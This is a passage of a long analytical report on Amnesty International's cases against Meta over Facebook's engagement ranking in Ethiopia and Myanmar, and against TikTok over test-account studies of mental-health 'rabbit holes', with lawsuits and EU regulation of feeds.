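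An undated internal document, probably from the second half of 2020, gives some of the weights:

| Response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Comment or reply to a story | 15 |
| "Love" or "care" reaction | 2 |
| Reshare | 1.5 |
| "Angry" reaction | 0 |

One comment counted as much as ten reshares. Facebook had stopped rewarding posts for angry reactions, but if the same weights applied in October 2021, a comment threatening Meareg would have added 15 to the measure. The company excluded some comments, such as those of a single character or those from anyone who had already made 250 that day, but the document mentions no exclusion for hateful ones.

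One employee noted in 2019 that, after MSI, a page's reach depended mostly on how well its posts drew reshares and comments. Another suspected that this "might cause really significant distortions that hurt users". MSI also favoured friends over pages, which by itself should have held back a page like "BDU Staff". Together, these effects would have limited a dull university page but helped one that published accusations. This account of what happened in Bahir Dar is plausible but inferred.

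Facebook also had evidence that a different design would do less harm. In a 2019 experiment, limiting how many times a post could be reshared reduced several kinds of harmful content, including calls to violence. It also lowered MSI, the measure that Facebook had told its staff to improve, but the other main measures of engagement did not change. "It's hard to get something shipped if it regresses MSI," another employee wrote. The result complicates Amnesty's explanation that the pursuit of advertising money drives amplification, because the safer feed did not make people use Facebook less. It is hardly a defence of Meta under the Guiding Principles, however, since it suggests that the company could have taken a useful precaution with little loss of engagement.

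### Zuckerberg and the emergency measures

An internal Facebook document from 2020 said that "current mitigation strategies are not enough" to stop harmful content from spreading in Ethiopia. In another, staff recorded Zuckerberg's views on "soft actions", meaning steps short of removing a post. They wrote that "Mark doesn't think we should go broad" and that the company would not launch these measures if they had "material trade-offs with MSI". Amnesty International said this evidence suggested that Zuckerberg had personally stopped such measures in high-risk countries like Ethiopia.

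The document is an employee's summary of what Zuckerberg thought, and it names Ethiopia as a country where Facebook would temporarily try soft actions because of the risk there. He seems to have resisted using them widely. Amnesty's press statement dates the document to 2021, but its report gives 20 April 2020, more than six months before the war. The document is still damaging to Meta because it implies that Zuckerberg was prepared to give up a safety measure if it reduced engagement, but it does not show that he refused one to Ethiopia during the fighting.

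Amnesty has a stronger case on "break-the-glass" measures, the temporary emergency settings that reduce Facebook's algorithmic amplification. Meta used them around the US presidential election of November 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, both during the Ethiopian war. In September 2020 one employee had suggested extending a related experiment to at-risk countries including Ethiopia, where the company's defences were "*much* weaker". The experiment was a daily check on why the most popular posts were spreading. Meta announced a limit on reshares in Ethiopia on 9 November 2021, a year into the war and six days after Meareg's death. The limit may have started earlier, and Amnesty accepts that some other measures may have been in place. Limiting reshares would not have stopped a post from rising because of its comments.

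Meta has since cut back its moderation. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that it would drop its fact-checkers in the United States to "dramatically reduce the amount of censorship" (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Meta also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, said it would stop using software to search for less serious violations and rely on users to report them, and began recommending more political posts again. Amnesty warned that the changes risked fuelling more mass violence. The fact-checking decision did not apply to Ethiopia, but greater reliance on users' reports is worrying because, in one case, a son reported threats for three weeks and got no answer. The truce in Tigray has meanwhile collapsed.

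### What the Rohingya have asked for

Rohingya refugees were seeking redress from Meta well before Amnesty took up the Ethiopian case. Youth groups in the camps of Cox's Bazar asked the company for $1 million, about 0.002 per cent of its 2021 profit of $46.7 billion, to fund an education project. Meta refused in February 2021, saying it did not directly engage in philanthropy. But the groups were asking for remedy, which a company owes under the Guiding Principles if it has contributed to a harm. By treating the request as one for charity, Meta avoided the question of whether it had contributed, which no law obliged it to answer.

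The groups also complained under the OECD guidelines. Governments that have signed up to the guidelines run national contact points, which can offer to mediate between a company and its critics but can't order the company to pay. The American contact point was considering the complaint in September 2022.

The largest claim is a class action that Rohingya refugees in the United States filed in California in December 2021, seeking $150 billion. Section 230, a 1996 American law, shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The plaintiffs tried to avoid it by arguing that Facebook's design was a defective product, and by asking the court to apply the law of Myanmar, where the harm happened. The suit also faced a time limit. California normally allows two years for a personal injury claim, and the atrocities were more than four years old. A federal judge dismissed the suit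 as too late, and the plaintiffs appealed. A time limit that runs from the injury applies even though victims could have said little about Facebook's ranking before the Facebook Papers emerged in 2021.

In the same month, lawyers in Britain notified Facebook of a parallel claim for Rohingya living outside the United States. Section 230 does not bind an English court, but the claimants would still have to prove that the company's negligence caused their injuries. That is a harder test than the one Amnesty applied, and they would need measurements that only Meta can supply.

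In January 2025 Rohingya campaigners and human rights groups asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, to investigate whether Meta had misled shareholders about its role in Myanmar. The Commission could establish that Meta hid what it knew without deciding whether Facebook caused any deaths. However, it could not order reparations for the refugees, which are their main demand.

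### The petition in Kenya

Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya in December 2022. His fellow petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, the Amnesty employee, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional organisation. Facebook users had falsely called Fisseha Tekle a TPLF agent. The petitioners want the court to order Meta to stop its algorithms from recommending hateful and violent posts and to hire more moderators. Abrham Meareg also wants a public apology.

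They are also asking for two compensation funds. In his account for Amnesty International, Abrham Meareg put the main one at 250 billion Kenyan shillings, or about $1.5 billion, for victims of violence that ordinary posts incited. The other is 50 billion shillings for violence linked to sponsored posts. The account gives the second fund's value as "$335 000", which must be a misprint, because a fifth of $1.5 billion is $300 million. At that rate, the two funds total about $1.8 billion. allAfrica's *Kenya* puts the claim at $2.4 billion, which is the value of 300 billion shillings at 125 to the dollar.

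Meta has argued for most of the case that Kenyan courts lack jurisdiction, because it is not registered in Kenya and its terms of service require users to bring disputes in the United States. Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected both arguments on 3 April 2025. According to Mwananchi's *Blow to Meta as court allows petition by Ethiopians to proceed*, he held that the case concerned effects on human rights, so neither the terms nor the company's location settled the question of jurisdiction. He also relied on the moderation centre in Nairobi, which was operating when the petitioners filed, three months before Sama ended that work.

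The ruling gives people outside the United States a way to sue that does not depend on American law. It may be more useful for claims about poor moderation than for claims about amplification, because the moderators worked in Nairobi, while Meta runs its ranking system from elsewhere. A court that accepted jurisdiction over both claims would still need evidence that the algorithm had promoted the posts about Meareg. Facebook's late admission that the posts broke its rules already provides much of the evidence for the moderation claim.

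Justice Mugambi found that the petition raised issues substantial enough for a larger panel and referred it to the Chief Justice, who appoints the panel's judges, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). Meta appealed against the ruling on jurisdiction. In October 2026 Foxglove, a British campaign group supporting Abrham Meareg, told Goldberg that it expected the appeal court's decision "any day now".

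Meta could probably afford the two funds. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion, ten times their value, to settle a suit by 29 US states over harm to young users. *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026) pointed out that those terms do little for Abrham Meareg. His case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026, for Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add. No court had yet heard the claim itself, almost four years after they filed it.

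## TikTok, young users and the demand for regulation

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, nobody outside Meta could compare what Facebook's ranking showed people with what they would otherwise have seen. TikTok is easier to test, because a researcher can open an account, behave in a chosen way and record what the app recommends. Amnesty did this in 2023 and again in 2025 to find out whether TikTok's "For You" feed, an endless stream of short videos picked for each user, draws young people with depression or anxiety into videos about despair and self-harm.

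Amnesty International published two reports on TikTok in November 2023. *Driven into the Darkness* covers the app's recommendations, and *I Feel Exposed* covers the data they are based on, which TikTok collects on what people do in the app and, in some parts of the world, outside it. Amnesty also complained that TikTok protects users unequally from country to country. In mid-2023, for example, the company announced that users aged 13 to 17 in most of Europe would no longer see personalised adverts. In the United States, it stopped only using activity outside the app to personalise adverts, and only for users aged 13 to 15.

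Callamard has been less prominent in this work than Lisa Dittmer, Amnesty's researcher on children's and young people's digital rights. In *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed risks pushing children and young people*, published by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, Dittmer said TikTok's business model was "geared more at keeping eyes glued on the platform" than at respecting young people's health.

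### The 2023 experiment

Amnesty's technical partners were the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, an American project that studies digital platforms, and AI Forensics, which investigates algorithms. In June and July 2023 they registered 40 accounts as 13-year-olds, the youngest users TikTok allows in most countries. Half were in the United States, and half used a Kenyan internet connection. Software ran each account for just under an hour a day for ten days.

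An account could signal an interest in only one way, by watching a recommended video twice if its description contained a word or hashtag from a list. It skipped other videos and never liked, commented, searched or followed, so as to avoid promoting harmful videos to real users. The accounts fell into four groups, each with its own list:

| What the accounts rewatched | Share of recommended videos with a mental health term |
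|---|---|
| Videos with any of 150 mental health terms | 40–55% in the US at the first peak, between days five and eight |
| The same, then from halfway only videos with any of 64 terms linked to overtly depressive content | A similar peak in the US, then a decline after day five |
| Videos with any of the 150 terms or any of 480 general ones, such as "comedy" | Under 1% in the US, 0.4–1.4% in Kenya |
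| Videos with any of the 480 general terms only | 2–4% for three of the five US accounts, 0.6–0.7% in Kenya |

The 150 terms included words as common as "sad" and "tired", so a matching video could be harmless. Amnesty therefore had people classify 540 videos from the first two groups. Three reviewers placed each video in one of nine categories of potentially harmful content or marked it as not relevant, and the majority decided. The share of potentially harmful videos rose from 17 per cent on the first day to 44 per cent on the tenth.

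Amnesty's headline finding was that, after five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were related to mental health and potentially harmful. This figure is a little high. The reviewers judged 62 per cent of the videos with a mental health term potentially harmful, and 18 per cent of those without one. At these rates, if half the videos in a feed have such a term, about 40 per cent of the feed is potentially harmful.

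"Potentially harmful" is also a broad label. Of the 147 videos that received it, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Another 20 glamorised or trivialised these things, or encouraged self-harm or suicide. Amnesty argues that even the milder videos can do damage when they fill a feed, but most of the videos shown to the accounts were sad rather than dangerous in themselves.

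The feeds changed faster when a person operated the accounts. A researcher ran one account each for Kenya, the Philippines and the United States for an hour, rewatching anything related to sadness or mental health, including videos with no hashtag indicating the topic. The American feed changed in less than three minutes, and from then on 57 per cent of its videos were about mental health struggles. The figure was 58 per cent from minute 12 in the Philippine feed and 72 per cent from minute 20 in the Kenyan one. These percentages exclude the videos shown before each feed changed, so the share over the whole hour would be lower.

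### What test accounts can measure

The comparison between groups is better evidence of amplification than any Amnesty had about Facebook. The accounts used the same app over the same period and differed mainly in what they rewatched, so most of the gap must come from TikTok's response to that behaviour. Real users also send stronger signals, such as likes and searches.

The accounts with mixed interests also rewatched mental health videos, but their feeds stayed almost free of them. Amnesty attributed this to the longer list of general terms and the greater supply of videos on subjects such as pets and travel. A teenager who watches sad videos among many others may therefore be at much less risk than one who watches little else. The American feeds also did not grow steadily more extreme. When the second group began to rewatch only overtly depressive videos, TikTok had few to offer, and mental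 health content as a whole declined.

Amnesty acknowledged that 40 accounts were too few for statistical tests. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the study ended, which left only two in Kenya's second group. Results also varied within groups. Four of the five American accounts in the first group had days when over 60 per cent of their videos matched the list, but the fifth never reached 45 per cent. The same list determined which videos the accounts rewatched and which ones the researchers counted. This could have led to an undercount, since some of the most extreme videos had no description.

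Amnesty repeated the work in France for *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), with the Algorithmic Transparency Institute and help from two researchers at Northeastern University. A researcher first ran three accounts by hand for three to four hours each, again posing as 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes almost every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. All three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within three hours.

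The automated part was better designed than in 2023. The team gave new accounts portions of the viewing history of one of the hand-run accounts, waited half an hour and collected the next 201 recommendations without responding to any of them. This let them compare the recommendations with the history. When sad videos that the account had watched made up 4.9 per cent of the history, almost 13 per cent of the recommendations were sad videos. When they made up 7.6 per cent of the history, the share rose to 16 per cent. Videos about self-harm had a weaker effect on the recommendations.

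These figures are much lower than those from the hand-run accounts. Sad and self-harm videos together never exceeded 21.4 per cent. Amnesty suggested that some of the original videos had disappeared and that a real phone may send TikTok more information. The apparent doubling is also hard to interpret because the original account had skipped videos on other subjects, so sad videos made up a larger share of what it chose to watch than of what TikTok had shown it. All of these results come from 12 accounts and one person's viewing history. The French tests confirm that the feed still concentrated sad videos two years later, but they don't establish how strongly it does so for a typical teenager.

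### From exposure to harm

The experiments used scripted accounts, so they could measure exposure but not harm. Amnesty relied on interviews for evidence of harm. Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, said that about 80 per cent of his feed related to mental health when he felt low, and that the sad videos kept coming after his mood had lifted. Seven other young adults in the Philippines described clusters of videos that affected their health. In France, Amnesty spoke to young people who had harmed themselves and to the parents of two 15-year-old girls who died by suicide.

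These accounts make the harm plausible, and Luis's account illustrates how a feed could prolong a bad period that it didn't start. But Amnesty found many of its Philippine interviewees through mental health organisations, and the French families belong to a collective that is suing TikTok. Their experiences can't show how common the problem is, or what would have happened to the same people with a different feed.

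One child's death has led to an official finding, which concerns Instagram. In 2022 a British coroner attributed the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell to self-harm, and found that both depression and "the negative effects of online content" had been affecting her. About 13 per cent of the posts she saw in her last six months reportedly related to suicide, depression or self-harm. Amnesty compared this figure with the higher percentages in its own tests, but noted that the categories might not match. The coroner ruled only on Russell's death and did not set a level above which a feed becomes dangerous.

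Wider research is less conclusive, and psychologists disagree about whether social media has contributed to the rise in depression and self-harm among the young. Many studies look at social media or screen time in general, mostly among American and European teenagers, so they can't isolate the effect of a recommendation algorithm. In a 2021 survey by England's National Health Service, 64 per cent of 11- to 16-year-olds with a probable mental disorder said they spent more time on social media than they intended, against 46 per cent of those unlikely to have one. This could be because heavy use worsens a disorder or because a disorder makes it harder to stop. Amnesty went too far in suggesting that TikTok may contribute to changes in the brain like those in drug addiction. Its evidence was a few small studies of people with compulsive habits, a limitation the US Surgeon General had noted when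 citing them.

### TikTok's response

TikTok sent Amnesty two letters in 2023. It said it bans posts that promote suicide or self-harm, breaks up repetitive runs of videos, and lets users reset their feeds or filter out keywords. Users under 18 also have a 60-minute daily limit, which they can extend by entering a passcode. In the second letter, TikTok disputed several claims about privacy but did not challenge the test results.

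In a 2024 risk assessment for European regulators, TikTok conceded that "certain types of concentrated content" may harm some viewers even when each video complies with its rules. It gave no figures for how often this happens and did not say what level it would consider acceptable. When Amnesty International asked in 2025 what had changed, most of the measures TikTok listed predated the first experiment, and an assessment of its effect on children's rights was still unfinished.

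TikTok also called it "a mischaracterisation" to suggest that it knows users' emotional states and recommends videos accordingly. The algorithm doesn't have to detect that somebody is sad, only that this person tends to rewatch a certain kind of video. But TikTok had told Amnesty in 2023 that its systems for breaking up repetitive content covered "misery, hopelessness, sadness". TikTok can therefore recognise such videos, and should be able to measure how many each teenager sees.

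### What Amnesty wants governments to do

Amnesty considers the business model itself the problem, so its proposals go well beyond better moderation. Across its reports and statements, it has asked governments to:

- ban advertising based on invasive tracking;
- forbid feeds based on profiling unless the user has freely opted in, and let those who opt in state their interests instead of having the platform infer them;
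- require technology companies by law to carry out human rights due diligence, including on their algorithms;
- set binding standards for how companies design their platforms;
- reverse the burden of proof, which would presumably mean that a company had to show its feed was safe before a regulator had to show it was dangerous.

Amnesty International has also suggested interim steps for TikTok, such as a daily cap on personalised recommendations to children and a list of subjects that users could search for but the feed would not promote.

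One objection to that last idea concerns free expression. A list broad enough to prevent a rabbit hole would also limit the reach of videos by people describing their own recovery, and the largest group of "potentially harmful" videos in Amnesty's sample showed people talking about their own experiences. Psychologists disagree about whether such posts help or hurt. Amnesty can reply that anyone who looked for the videos could still find them, but their makers would lose most of their audience. Turning off profiling by default is fairer to them because it doesn't single out a subject.

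It would, however, make TikTok less useful. Facebook could show posts from friends instead, but TikTok built its feed around strangers' videos. Personal recommendations also help isolated young people, including LGBTI teenagers, to find others like them. Amnesty answers that people who want a personalised feed could still have one by choosing their interests. This restores some of the usefulness and some of the risk, since a depressed teenager might well choose mental health as an interest.

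Companies would lose money too, because profiling makes adverts more valuable and keeps people watching. In Amnesty's view, a business model that depends on violating rights deserves no protection. Some evidence suggests that companies could afford the change. The European Union already bans targeted advertising to minors, and TikTok still operates there, although a ban covering adults would cost it far more. Facebook's 2019 experiment with limits on resharing also reduced harmful content without lowering most measures of engagement.

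It is less clear whether feeds without profiling would reduce the harm, because Amnesty's experiments did not test any. Even the accounts that watched only general videos had personalised feeds, built around pets and travel. The best evidence is from France, where self-harm videos had fewer views, likes and comments than harmless ones. A feed that showed everyone the most popular videos would probably contain fewer self-harm videos. But it could still promote an accusation that a whole town was arguing about, so removing profiling may help depressed teenagers more than people accused online, as Meareg Amare was.

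In all of Amnesty's cases the company holds the data, and reversing the burden of proof would address that problem. But no company could prove that its feed never harms anyone, so legislators would have to define an acceptable level of risk and how to measure it. Compulsory due diligence is a milder version of the same idea, and European Union law already requires a form of it.

### The European Union and the Meta settlement

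The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the European Union to assess each year the risks their systems create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. They must also offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, though they need not make it the default. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It opened its case against TikTok in February 2024, three months after Amnesty's first reports.

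*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings that the European Commission issued in 2026. In February, the Commission objected to TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised feed. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July. On 6 November, the Commission said that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor adequately reduced the risk of rabbit holes, in which the feed shows people endless similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it warns of harm to "vulnerable adults and minors", so its concern extends beyond children.

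Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported officials as saying that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that they knew of no similar earlier action anywhere in the world. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of the risks itself but had not analysed them properly. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), and can challenge the evidence before any final decision.

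The Commission's case is easier to prove than a claim for compensation, because it has to show that TikTok handled a foreseeable risk badly, not that the feed made any particular child ill. Amnesty's experiments are well suited to showing this because they measure exposure and test whether TikTok's safeguards work. In Amnesty International France's *UE. Les conclusions de la Commission sur l’effet « spirale »*, Dittmer welcomed the findings as matching Amnesty's own and called for new rules that reverse the burden of proof and set binding design standards.

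In the United States, the pressure on platforms came through the courts. In August 2026, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement that ended a suit by 29 states and, according to Amnesty International USA (2026), covers 47. Meta also promised specific design changes to make its apps safer. Justin Mazzola, the American section's deputy director of research, called the deal "a turning point not just for Meta, but all social media". Other companies will notice how much Meta agreed to pay over alleged harm to young users. But the settlement doesn't decide whether Meta's designs caused that harm, and it doesn't bind TikTok.

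### Banning children from social media

Amnesty opposes bans that would keep children off TikTok altogether, despite its findings about 13-year-olds. Dittmer, Candia and Dhman (2026), in *Children’s Digital Rights Need More Than a False Promise of Safety*, argue that young people also rely on social media platforms for community, information and activism. A ban would not change the feed for anyone who evades it or is old enough to join, as Luis was at 21. Platforms would also have to check ages, which means collecting more personal data from both children and adults.

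France has tried twice to set the age limit at 15. The European Commission found that the first law, passed in July 2023, did not conform with EU law, and the French government never put it into effect. In July 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hailed a new ban as "leading the way in Europe". France's top court blocked it in August over concerns about privacy and freedom of expression, which are also Amnesty's main concerns. Australia bans under-16s, but Dittmer and colleagues point to evidence that children there are still using the platforms.

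A ban could protect some children even if many others evade it, and the alternative that Amnesty prefers is slow. A child who was 13 when the Commission opened its case against TikTok was at least 15 by the time it issued its preliminary findings on rabbit holes, old enough to join the platform under the French law.
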